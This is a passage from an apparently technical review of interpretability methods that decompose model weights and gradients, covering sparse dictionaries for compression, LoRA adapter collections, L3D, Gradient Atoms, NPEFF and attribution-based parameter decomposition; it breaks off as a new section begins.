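where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary and each column of $S$ has at most $s$ nonzero entries. Each column of $W$ is thus one training sample, and the method rebuilds it from its own choice of dictionary directions.

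The method has no trained encoder. It alternates between updating the codes and updating the dictionary, as classical sparse coding does. For the dictionary updates it uses K-SVD, a 2006 algorithm that *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts among the foundations of the field. The codes can be negative, so the method avoids one of the problems an SAE would have.

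Makhov and colleagues tested the method both with and without information about activations. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B after each method reduced the storage for its weight matrices by 20 per cent:

| Method | Uses activations | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 57.6% | 11.6 |
| SVD | no | 23.9% | 2,900,000 |
| Sparse dictionary | no | 24.5% | 330,000 |
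| SVD-LLM | yes | 37.6% | 170 |
| CoSpaDi | yes | 42.7% | 64 |

The sparse dictionary did better than SVD in both settings, which is some evidence that the columns of a weight matrix don't all lie near one low-dimensional subspace. But without activations, the dictionary reduced the model's accuracy to about chance on these benchmarks.

The two versions minimise different errors. The version without activations minimises the squared error in the weights, $\lVert W - \tilde{W} \rVert^2$. The other runs the model on 256 passages, collects a layer's inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, and minimises the squared error in the layer's output, $\lVert XW - X\tilde{W} \rVert^2$. Suppose activations typically have size 1,000 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An error of 0.01 in the weights applied to the first direction changes the output by 10, while an error of 1 in those applied to the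 second changes it by only 0.1. Yet the squared error in the weights is 10,000 times larger for the second. Since massive activations make such differences common in language models, an SAE trained to reconstruct weights would probably use much of its capacity on details that barely affect the output.

CoSpaDi doesn't directly test whether weights have sparse features, because its codes are far less sparse than an SAE's. Its best setting let each column use half of the dictionary. By the researchers' storage formula, a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix would get 1,092 dictionary directions and 546 nonzero coefficients per column at that setting, and 1,365 directions and 273 coefficients at the sparsest setting they tried. The storage budget rules out a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, since it would take up more space than the original square matrix. *COMPOT* (2026), a related compression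 method, requires dictionary directions to be at right angles, so it can't represent superposition.

In another experiment, Makhov and colleagues shared one dictionary between several layers of Llama-2-7B. At 20 per cent compression, average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 59.3 per cent, and perplexity fell from 16.0 to 11.7. This suggests different layers have useful directions in common, which would also help with the shortage of samples. But sharing allows a larger dictionary within the same budget, so the gain doesn't come only from common structure. The researchers wanted to save storage and did not examine whether any of the directions has a meaning.

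### A collection of face adapters

In a collection of fine-tuned models, each model's whole weight update can serve as one sample. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), by Amil Dravid and colleagues, describes the largest such collection used in this line of work. The team fine-tuned an image generator more than 60,000 times, each time with a small LoRA adapter that made it generate one particular face. They found directions in the space of adapters that change a property of the face, and could make new adapters by sampling from that space.

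An adapter's weights can thus contain readable information about what it does. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) found the same for artistic style, where 3,360 adapters covering 140 styles clustered by style. Neither result requires sparse features, since a dense representation can also place similar adapters close together.

Grävinghoff and colleagues trained their autoencoder on part of the face collection, which has 64,974 rank-one adapters of 99,648 numbers each but covers only 9,256 synthetic identities. They sampled 8,192 adapters and used about 5,734 for training. An SAE with 4,096 latents would have had 1.4 training adapters per latent. With the full collection, it would still have had only 16 adapters and just over two identities per latent.

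Their autoencoder is a transformer that cuts an adapter into 312 pieces of 320 numbers and encodes each piece as 256 numbers, so the encoding is about 80 per cent as large as the adapter. It is trained only to reconstruct adapters accurately, with no penalty on active units and no information about the faces.

The researchers then checked whether operations that work on the raw adapter weights also work on the codes. To edit a face, they used a form of linear regression to find the direction in code space that best predicts a label, such as "bald", and moved an adapter's code along it. The face gradually lost its hair while its expression and skin tone stayed the same, even though only 2.5 per cent of the adapters had that label. Edits for sex and eyeglasses also worked well, but the edit for an oval face barely changed anything. The same method made a face bald just as well when applied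 to the raw weights, so the autoencoder preserved this structure but wasn't needed to find it.

This result is encouraging for SAEs, but limited. It shows that some properties correspond roughly to directions in the space of updates, at least among adapters that share a base model and a training recipe. But the regression used labels to find these directions, and an SAE would have to find them without labels. The regression also had far more coefficients than samples, and Grävinghoff and colleagues point out that the data don't determine a unique direction. Some test adapters encode the same person as adapters in the training set, which inflates the directions' test scores.

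The individual numbers in the code don't seem to have separate meanings. When the researchers drew each number independently from its usual range, the decoded adapters produced nearly the same face every time. To get varied faces, they had to sample along principal components, which preserve the correlations between numbers. They explain that nothing in the training encourages the code's axes to line up with the ways the adapters differ, which an SAE's sparsity penalty is supposed to do.

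The first principal component of the codes explains 3.1 per cent of their variance, and the first 256 explain only 40.9 per cent. A large set of sparse features would spread the variance this broadly, but so would variation with no simple structure. Training an SAE on the same adapters would directly test which explanation is right, although the small number of samples might make a negative result hard to interpret.

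The autoencoder did make adapters more robust to noise. The researchers added random noise to the raw weights and to the codes, scaled to the spread of the values. When the noise was three quarters of the spread, most of the raw adapters no longer produced faces, but adapters decoded from the noisy codes still produced recognisable people. The decoder has evidently learned what a valid face adapter looks like. That is useful for generating adapters, but it gives little information about the parts they are made of.

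A single pass of encoding and decoding an adapter lost only about 0.4 per cent of the variance in its weights, but it visibly changed the image. The person stayed recognisable, and nine more passes changed the image less than the first had. An SAE would probably reconstruct the weights much less accurately, so researchers would have to test its latents by checking what the rebuilt adapters do.

### Weights read through an activation dictionary

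Researchers can also train an SAE on activations and multiply its dictionary directions by the model's weights. The SAE then has billions of activations to learn from, and the products show how the model uses each direction. Bricken and colleagues did this for the output of their one-layer model by calculating each latent's logit weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) extended the idea to deeper models and to attention.

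For a latent with encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$, both written as rows, they calculate four products:

$$e\,W_E^\top, \qquad N_{\text{final}}(d)\,W_U, \qquad N_{\text{attn}}(d)\,W_Q, \qquad N_{\text{attn}}(d)\,W_K.$$

The first compares the encoder direction with every token's embedding to indicate which input tokens tend to activate the latent. The second gives the latent's logit weights. The last two show what the latent contributes to the queries and keys of one attention head in the next layer. How strongly one position attends to another depends on the inner product of the first position's query and the second position's key, so the inner product of one latent's query with another's key estimates how strongly the first latent makes a position attend to positions where the second is active. $N$ is the normalisation the model applies before each step.

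Liu and Deng applied this to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They classified a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. By the second product, about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models passed all three tests on average. The exact share depends on the thresholds they chose, but varying them had little effect on the pattern across layers.

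In Gemma, semantic latents were most common in the first and last layers. In Llama, the two token products gave opposite patterns. With the input product, many latents were semantic in early layers and almost none were after the first third of the model. With the output product, almost none were semantic at first, but over half were in the last layer. The two models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end, while Llama uses separate ones. Someone who looked only at logit weights would therefore miss what many early latents in Llama do.

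The researchers calculated how each latent would divide its attention among all the latents in the dictionary. They looked for latents that would give more than 95 per cent of their attention to ten others in at least one head, and for latents that would receive a large share of several others' attention. Both kinds exist at every depth. In the Gemma models, their number rises and falls every two layers, which matches how Gemma's layers alternate between attending to nearby text and attending to the whole text.

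These products only predict what a latent will do, so Liu and Deng tested some of the predictions by ablation. They ran the model on the text that activated a latent most strongly, set the latent to zero and left everything else at that layer unchanged. For comparison, they did the same to another latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of about the same length, but for which the weights did not predict the effect.

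| Predicted role of the latent | Quantity measured | Pairs with a larger effect than the control | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes related tokens | Score of its top token | 88–100% | Change of 0.8–7.1, against 0.02–0.13 |
| Directs attention from its position | Attention from that position | 93–100% | 43–2,161 times the control |
| Attracts attention to its position | Attention from later positions | 88–98% | 9–37 times the control |

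The ranges cover different layers and models, and the sizes are medians.

The token result is more informative than the attention results because many layers lie between most of these latents and the output, and those layers could have cancelled the direct effect. The attention tests measure effects in the next layer, where little can intervene. They mainly confirm that the products still predict effects well when other latents are active and the model normalises the whole activation. The ratios in all three tests are large partly because the controls were ones for which the weights predicted a small effect. The tests also give little evidence about what a latent does when it fires weakly, because each was tested on its strongest example.

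Liu and Deng acknowledge that the ablations can't confirm the first product, which concerns what a latent reads, because removing a latent takes away only what it writes. Their products also leave out the MLPs, where a similar attempt by Cunningham and colleagues using single directions had failed.

The dictionary's faults also carry over to this method. If training the dictionary with another random seed gives different latents, the products change too. Even for a reliable latent, a product such as $N_{\text{attn}}(d)\,W_Q$ uses the whole matrix $W_Q$. It shows how strongly an attention head responds to one direction, but it doesn't separate the weights responsible for that response from the weights that do something else.

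## Sparse dictionaries learned from gradients

Every input to a trained network gives its own gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient is a vector with one number for every weight, and each number is the rate at which some measure of error changes as that weight increases. For an example $x_i$, weights $\theta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$,

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; x_i).$$

Ten thousand texts therefore provide ten thousand vectors in parameter space. This removes the shortage of samples that makes it hard to train a dictionary on weights, but each vector still has one entry for every weight in the network. For a model with 4 billion weights, 5,000 gradients contain 20 trillion numbers, so researchers use only part of a model, compress the gradients, or both.

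### What makes two gradients similar

Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, gave the basic argument for using gradients to find mechanisms. If a model uses the same module for two predictions, the gradients for the weights in that module should be similar, while those for irrelevant weights should be near zero. They computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by the angles between their gradients. Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model continues a numerical sequence and the next token varies, but in most clusters the examples share the same next token, usually for a similar reason.

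Clustering assigns each token to one group, as if a single mechanism produced the prediction. Michaud and colleagues thought this was probably unrealistic, because the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes, which suggests several mechanisms contribute. A sparse dictionary can instead represent each gradient as a sum of a few directions.

A single weight matrix shows why it is plausible to write a gradient as a sparse sum. Suppose $W$ maps an activation $x$ to $Wx$, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for $W$ is then the rank-one matrix $\delta x^\top$. If the activation contains two features, $x = 2d_1 + d_2$, the gradient is $2\,\delta d_1^\top + \delta d_2^\top$, so a sparse activation gives a sparse sum. But each part also depends on $\delta$, so with 1,000 input features and 100 common directions for $\delta$, there could be 100,000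 different parts.

The inner product of two such gradients is

$$\langle \delta_1 x_1^\top,\ \delta_2 x_2^\top \rangle = (\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)(x_1 \cdot x_2),$$

so similar activations are not enough to make the gradients similar. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each on two questions, and the right answers are "yes" and "no" respectively. At the logits, the two values of $\delta$ are $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Even if the model processes both questions in exactly the same way, the gradients point in opposite directions. Examples with the same next token, on the other hand, tend to have similar values of $\delta$ however the model arrives at that token.

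A gradient also doesn't show which weights are contributing to the output. In a model that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights of 3 and 0, both weights have the same gradient on the input $(1, 1)$, although the second adds nothing to the output. A gradient dictionary describes changes to the weights that would affect the output, and its directions don't have to add up to the network's weights.

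### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a method called L3D. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. The method is local because it uses gradients, which measure the slope only at the network's current weights.

L3D does not use the ordinary training loss, which would give almost no gradient on examples that a network already gets right. Instead, it pairs each input $x_i$ with the network's output $y_r$ on another, randomly chosen input and computes

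$$g = \nabla_W D\big(f(x_i, W),\, y_r\big)\big|_{W = W_0},$$

where $W_0$ is the trained weights and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. $D$ is a normalised squared error for the toy networks and the KL divergence for real models. The gradient shows how to move the output on $x_i$ towards or away from another output that the network really produces, and it needs no labels. The researchers also considered a uniform output and the average output as references. All three seemed to work in early trials, but they did not compare them rigorously.

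The dictionary consists of two learned linear maps. $V^{\text{in}}$ turns a gradient into one number for each component, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns those numbers back into a gradient:

$$c = V^{\text{in}} g, \qquad \hat{g} = V^{\text{out}}\, \text{TopK}(c), \qquad L = \frac{\lVert g - \hat{g} \rVert_2}{\lVert g \rVert_2}.$$

Across a batch, the TopK step keeps the 10% of numbers with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two maps to reduce $L$. Each column of $V^{\text{out}}$ is a unit-length direction in parameter space, called a subnetwork. The codes can be negative and the encoder has no bias, so L3D avoids both problems that SAEs have with steering vectors. To save memory, L3D also restricts each component to low-rank changes in the network's weight matrices.

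### Recovery of known circuits in toy networks

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks that they had trained on sparse inputs. The first was Elhage and colleagues' toy model with five features in two dimensions. L3D found five components, one for each feature, and their encoder directions were almost exactly parallel to the true ones. The reconstruction error was 19 per cent, which the researchers attributed to interference when several features are active.

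In that network the features overlap, but each encoder and decoder weight belongs to only one of them. The second network had to output ten different linear combinations of its ten inputs through five hidden units, so the same weights had to serve several inputs. L3D again found one component per input, with an error of 6.4 per cent. The coefficients calculated from the components matched the true ones well ($r^2 = 0.92$).

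The third network had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group were always active together. L3D had eight components available, used one for each group, and left the other two dead. Without the spare components, training often got stuck. Each group should need a rank-five component, but rank-one components reconstructed the gradients nearly as well, so a good reconstruction did not reveal the true rank.

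The fourth network squared each of five inputs, using four nonlinear hidden layers. L3D found a component for each input, but with an error of 32 per cent. The researchers think much of this error came from keeping only a tenth of the codes, which with five components allows an average of half a component per example. With three components, L3D found circuits for only three of the inputs. With ten or fifteen, the error fell and the components still corresponded to single inputs, but a few more of them were dead.

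The researchers also tested the components by moving the weights along one of them, from $W_0$ to $W_0 + s v_k$. In the first network, this mainly changed the output for the matching feature and could switch it off completely. In the squaring network, large moves eventually affected other outputs too, but much less than the intended one. This is causal evidence that a gradient at one point can identify a direction that remains useful some distance away.

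These tests favoured the method because the researchers knew how many circuits to expect and chose the number of components accordingly. The experiments with three to fifteen components suggest that a wrong number needn't ruin the result, but they cover a network with only five circuits. The researchers did not run an activation SAE on the same networks for comparison.

### L3D on a language model and a vision model

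Chrisman and colleagues then applied L3D to one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They used 100 components and 10,000 passages of 16 tokens each. The error was 40 per cent of the gradient's length, or about 16 per cent of its squared length.

The L3D paper shows the strongest examples for every component that was ever active, and highlights ten that it describes as "cherry-picked". One responds to "Once upon" and affects the score of "a", and another responds to "Thank" and affects "you". A third affects a wider range of next words, including "hospital" after "They went to the" and "phone" after "talked on the". A fourth, which L3D uses for 41 per cent of inputs, has no obvious theme.

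The researchers judged most of the full set interpretable, but they collected no blind ratings and left readers to interpret individual components. Many of the clear components are tied to a particular next word, as Michaud and colleagues' clusters are. The examples don't show whether the component contains the weights that recognise "Once upon" or only a direction that changes the score of "a".

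In a block of the vision model MobileNetV3-Small, the error was lower, at 23 per cent, but the components looked harder to interpret, and 40 per cent were dead. Some responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds. The researchers call both experiments preliminary and mainly qualitative. They reported interventions only for the toy networks, so the experiments on real models provide no causal evidence that the components work as separate circuits.

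L3D may also miss a mechanism that every input uses, because it looks for directions that matter to only some examples. The researchers ask whether such a mechanism, a kind of "scaffolding" for the others, should count as a circuit.

### Gradient Atoms

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, used the training gradients of a larger model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, to find out what it had learned from fine-tuning. Rosser added a rank-8 LoRA adapter, with 2.2 million trainable weights, to two attention matrices in each layer and fine-tuned it on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. Rosser then computed the gradient of the ordinary training loss on each pair with respect to the adapter's weights.

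Small changes in some directions of weight space affect the loss far more than equal changes in others, and those directions can dominate the gradients. Rosser corrects for this with EKFAC, an approximation to the curvature of the loss. For each of the adapter's 136 matrices, the method keeps the 50 directions of highest curvature, the columns of $Q_m$, and divides the gradient's component along each one by the square root of its curvature $\lambda$:

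$$\hat{g}_i^{(m)} = \frac{Q_m^\top g_i^{(m)}}{\sqrt{\lambda_m + \epsilon}}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, a gradient with components 10 and 1, along directions with curvature 100 and 1, becomes $(1, 1)$. Rosser joins the results for all 136 matrices into a vector of 6,800 numbers and scales it to length 1.

The next step is sparse dictionary learning without a trained encoder:

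$$\hat{g}_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j.$$

The directions $d_j$ are the atoms, and a penalty keeps most of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ at zero. Reversing the projection turns an atom into a change to the adapter's weights. Since there are only 500 atoms in 6,800 dimensions, the dictionary doesn't test whether gradients contain more directions than dimensions, the case SAEs were designed for. It was also learned from only ten gradients per atom, far fewer samples than SAEs for activations usually have per latent.

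To judge an atom, Rosser takes the set $S_j$ of the top 20 training examples that use it and averages the cosine similarities between their original gradients:

$$\text{coherence}(j) = \frac{1}{|S_j|(|S_j| - 1)} \sum_{a \neq b \in S_j} \cos(g_a, g_b).$$

If 20 gradients have an average similarity of $c$, their common direction accounts for about $(1 + 19c)/20$ of their squared length. That is 74 per cent at a coherence of 0.725, the highest that Rosser found, about 15 per cent at 0.1, and 5 per cent if the gradients are at right angles to one another.

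### The coherent atoms and the other 457

Of the 500 atoms, five had a coherence above 0.5, 38 were between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 (91 per cent) were below 0.1.

Rosser used the top examples to label the best five atoms as short factual answers, grammar editing, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic, and classification into several categories. Other atoms below 0.5 include code generation, bulleted lists, numbered lists, and replies that ask the user for missing input. Several tasks have more than one atom, much as several SAE latents can cover one concept. For example, three atoms cover grammar correction.

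Some atoms with coherence above 0.1 lack a clear meaning. The ninth most coherent atom, at 0.298, combines code, translations and operations on sets, and others have labels as broad as "neutral informational answers". Rosser assigned the labels by reading the examples, without independent ratings.

The published list stops at the fiftieth atom, so it describes only seven of the atoms at or below the 0.1 threshold. These seven include broad code generation, summarisation and general knowledge questions, which makes them hard to distinguish from some of the atoms just above the threshold. Rosser considers most of the atoms outside the top 43 to be noise or overly broad mixtures, but the study has no test that separates noise from mixtures.

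Changing the sparsity penalty did not help much. At 0.01, a typical atom was active on about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples, and only about 20 atoms had a coherence above 0.1. At the chosen penalty of 0.1, a typical atom was active on about 100 examples. At 1.0, every coefficient was zero. This would happen with any vectors of length 1, because in the standard objective of the software Rosser used, a penalty that high outweighs any possible gain from using an atom.

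Ten gradients per atom may be too few. The coherence score can also underrate atoms, because Rosser finds them in the corrected gradients but measures coherence in the original ones. Suppose two gradients share a component of size 1 along a direction with curvature 1, and each also has an unrelated component of size 10 along its own direction with curvature 100. Their similarity is $1/101$, about 0.01, before the correction and $\tfrac12$ after it. An atom that correctly found the shared direction would therefore get a low coherence score. The study also doesn't report coherence for random groups of 20 examples, so there is no baseline for judging whether a score is high.

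### Steering with atoms

Rosser chose five atoms, edited the adapter's weights by adding or subtracting each atom at five strengths, and counted how often the expected behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions. About 60 of the questions naturally invited the behaviour, and the rest were neutral.

| Atom's label | Coherence | Before steering | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
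| Code generation | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is the strongest result, because damage to the model could make a behaviour disappear but is unlikely to produce bulleted lists in 94 per cent of its answers. The decreases are harder to interpret. At high strengths the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent, and incoherent text contains few proper yes-or-no answers. A random change of the same size would have been a useful control, but the study doesn't report one.

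The smaller increases are weak evidence too. With 100 questions, each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the table gives the best of ten settings for each atom. Rosser detected the behaviours with simple text patterns, such as a first line that starts with "Yes" or "No", so the tests measure the form of the answer and not whether it is right.

The atom labeled as missing input shows that labels can be misleading. When Rosser steered against it, the model's reply changed from a request for the input to "Okay." Rosser suggests that the atom may represent a difference between terse and wordy answers.

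Coherence did not predict which atoms would steer well. The most coherent of the five raised its behaviour by 12 points, while the atom for bulleted lists, whose coherence was just above the 0.1 threshold, raised its behaviour by 61. Some of the 457 atoms below the threshold might therefore steer well too, but Rosser did not test any of them.

### Comparisons with activation dictionaries

Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed criticism of either L3D or Gradient Atoms, and neither study compares its dictionary with an activation SAE. The closest comparison comes from Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, which they have since revised with newer models. They argue that the gradient for one answer captures only part of what a model does on an example. Their method, NPEFF, uses the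 gradients for all possible answers $y$, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them:

$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)^\top.$$

For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F(x) \Delta$ approximates how much the model's predictions on $x$ will change. NPEFF compresses the matrices $F(x)$ with random projections, then represents them as non-negative sums of shared rank-one components. A version that needs less compute uses only the gradient for the model's top answer.

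Matena and Raffel compared the methods on SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter language model, by looking at the 16 examples that used each component most. The table gives the percentage of components for which the model made the same prediction on all 16, and the percentage for which the correct answer was always the same but the prediction was not. They take the second pattern as the clearest sign of a factor that influences a prediction without determining it.

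| Method | Same prediction: 2 / 10 / 151 classes | Same correct answer only: 2 / 10 / 151 classes |
|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69 / 36 / 23 | 15 / 1.9 / 20.5 |
| Top-answer gradients | 70 / 95 / 87 | 14.6 / 0.3 / 1.8 |
| Gradient clusters | 100 / 100 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Activation SAE | 10 / 6 / 4 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 6.3 |

When there are many classes, components from gradients of the model's top answer mostly group examples by that answer. Rosser's gradients come from whole responses, so the percentages don't transfer directly, but the same tendency would favour atoms for stereotyped answers.

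The table is weaker evidence against SAEs. An SAE latent can represent a meaningful property of the text without determining the answer, and the study's SAEs were small. The SAEs for two of the three tasks had 512 latents for 960-dimensional activations, and no SAE had more than about 120 training examples per latent. People found a common theme in 78 per cent of the NPEFF components on one task and 90 per cent on another, but they did not rate the SAE latents.

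A gradient component has the practical advantage of specifying a change to the weights. When Matena and Raffel changed the weights along NPEFF components, predictions on a component's top examples moved, on average, 12.5 to 45 times as far as on random examples, depending on the task. Top-answer gradients did slightly better, at 15.5 to 51 times. These directions matter to those groups of examples, but the researchers warn against treating them as algorithms, since the test doesn't show how the model computes the answer.

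Two other studies show that gradients contain useful structure, though neither trains a sparse dictionary on weight gradients. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) finds the main directions of a matrix built from gradients. In small networks that do modular arithmetic, these directions recover the Fourier features that the networks are known to use. In Gemma 3 270M, they recover grammatical features better than PCA on activations does, but the study does not compare them with an SAE on that model.

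In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE on 10,000 gradients per concept. They took the gradients with respect to the embedding of a word in an image generator's prompt, so the SAE found ways to change an input rather than parts of the weights.

### Task formats and mechanisms

Rosser argues that the atoms reflect shared computational strategies because they group examples by type of task instead of by topic. But the types of task also differ in the form of their answers. Two trivia questions may depend on facts stored in different weights, yet both train the model to give a short answer and stop. Their gradients could be similar for that reason alone. Differences in answer form would also explain the separate atoms for bulleted and numbered lists just as well as separate mechanisms would.

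Gradients shared between examples can still matter for how a model learns. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that they lead to solutions that generalise. But how training on a group of examples would change a model is a different question from how the model already handles them.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the format and the task independently. Arithmetic questions could call for a number, a written explanation or a yes-or-no verdict, and the yes-or-no questions could also cover geography and grammar. An atom for arithmetic should respond to all the arithmetic questions, while an atom for a format should respond to one answer format across all subjects. Neither L3D nor Gradient Atoms has been tested this way on a language model. A random network would be another useful control, because examples with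 the same next token can have similar gradients there too.

Even an atom that passed these tests would only be a direction in which to change the weights. To show that the model already contains a separate mechanism, researchers would need to identify part of the existing weights and remove it. Bushnaq and Sharkey, who co-wrote the L3D paper, also work on methods that divide up the weights themselves, including in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

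## Toy networks whose mechanisms are spread across weights

A dictionary can describe a layer's activations well without matching the units the network computes with. In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation is likely to produce this mismatch. They distinguish features of the activations, which explain statistical patterns in the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. To make the second idea more precise, they suggest looking for the features that give the simplest causal graph of the whole network, with the fewest connections between features in different layers.

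### Features of the activations and features of the model

One example is an MLP that approximates $x^2$ for a single number $x$. It has ten neurons, each of which applies a ReLU to a multiple of $x$ plus a constant, and one row of output weights combines their activations into the answer. The output therefore depends only on the activations' component along one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, the direction of the output weights. An SAE or PCA receives only the activations, so nothing in its input identifies that direction.

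In a version with three neurons, the neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x-2)$. For $x = 1, 2, 3$, the activations are $(1,0,0)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(3,2,1)$. With output weights $(1,2,2)$, the network returns the squares 1, 4 and 9. With output weights $(1,1,1)$, it returns 1, 3 and 6. Both networks have the same activations, so analyzing them cannot show which function a network computes.

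In a network this small, anyone can read the output weights directly, so the Apollo researchers describe a larger case, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and write the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each function needs ten neurons and so takes up a ten-dimensional subspace, which overlaps with many others. Perhaps only one direction in each subspace matters to later layers. An SAE would probably return many other directions from these subspaces. The inputs that activate these latents most strongly could look related to a particular task, so the latents might seem almost interpretable, but their connections to the next layer would look very complicated.

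These thought experiments show that the activations at one layer don't determine the model's features, but they don't show how often SAEs get the features wrong in practice.

Critics replied that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides concepts differently from the model. Suppose a model handles colour and shape separately, but an SAE has a latent for red squares. Someone who reads the latent still learns that the model represents redness and squareness. The authors answered that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which represent the activations without error and can be linearly combined to build any feature. In their view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from its later computations.

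They also noted that SAEs don't always learn combined latents. If three features from one family and three from another are active together, an SAE needs six active latents to represent each feature separately, but nine to represent every pair with one feature from each family. Whichever description is sparser, the model may not use it.

Steering and removal tests can rule out latents that track patterns the model ignores in the data. They are less useful for ruling out a latent whose direction is only close to the one the model uses, because steering or removing it will also change the output.

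Another critic pointed out that weights alone don't show what a computation is about. The same weights could be safe on one kind of input and unsafe on another, so interpreting them requires looking at data. This objection is correct, but it isn't a reason to prefer activations at a single layer over methods that use both weights and data.

The authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument and that ordinary transcoders have some of the same problems as SAEs. They claimed only that a good decomposition very likely needs information about how the model uses its activations. The weights contain that information.

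### Three mechanisms in a matrix of rank two

Singular value decomposition (SVD) can return too few parts, as the earlier matrix with columns $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ showed. Its transpose has three outputs, each of which reads one of these directions:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} d_1^\top \\ d_2^\top \\ d_3^\top \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

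As before, a ReLU removes the interference. The input $d_2$ gives $(-\tfrac12, 1, -\tfrac12)$ before the ReLU and $(0, 1, 0)$ after it.

The transpose also has rank two and equal singular values, so SVD again returns two arbitrary parts. If we choose the axes, they are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

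For the input $d_2$, one part gives $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ and the other gives $(0, \tfrac34, -\tfrac34)$. Neither part alone gives $(0, 1, 0)$ after the ReLU, so responding to a single feature requires both parts.

A sum of three rank-one components can represent the three mechanisms:

$$W = e_1 d_1^\top + e_2 d_2^\top + e_3 d_3^\top,$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For the input $d_2$, the component $e_2 d_2^\top$ alone gives $(0, 1, 0)$. The other two add only the values of $-\tfrac12$, which the ReLU removes anyway. Each feature therefore needs just one component.

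Infinitely many other sets of three rank-one matrices also sum to $W$, so the sum alone doesn't identify the mechanisms. These three components stand out because the network needs so few of them on any one input. Parameter decomposition searches for components with that property.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights of a network as one vector $\theta^*$ and splits it into components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each the same length as $\theta^*$. A component can therefore include weights from any number of layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue using neurons in several layers. The researchers expect a single vector in parameter space to account for that fact, and removing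 that vector should change nothing on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

The components are trained to have three properties. The first is that they sum to the original weights, so one loss is the mean squared error between $\theta^*$ and $\sum_c P_c$. Without this condition, the components could reproduce the network's behaviour through a different computation from the one the network uses.

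The network should also need few components on each input. Testing every combination of removed components would take too many runs, so APD estimates each component's effect from the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. Across a batch of inputs, it keeps a fixed number of the components with the largest estimated effects. For each input, it adds up the kept components, runs the network with only the summed weights, and trains the components to reproduce the original output. In some experiments, the researchers also trained the components to reproduce the original hidden activations, since different computations can produce the same output.

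Finally, each component should be simple, here meaning that its matrices have low rank and lie in few layers. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so the loss raises each singular value of the active components' matrices to a power $p$ between 0 and 1 and sums the results. With $p = \tfrac12$, two singular values of 1 contribute 2 to the sum, while one singular value of 2 contributes only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The loss therefore favours putting a component's strength into fewer directions.

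APD doesn't divide the biases, which stay on for every input.

### Mechanisms recovered from three toy networks

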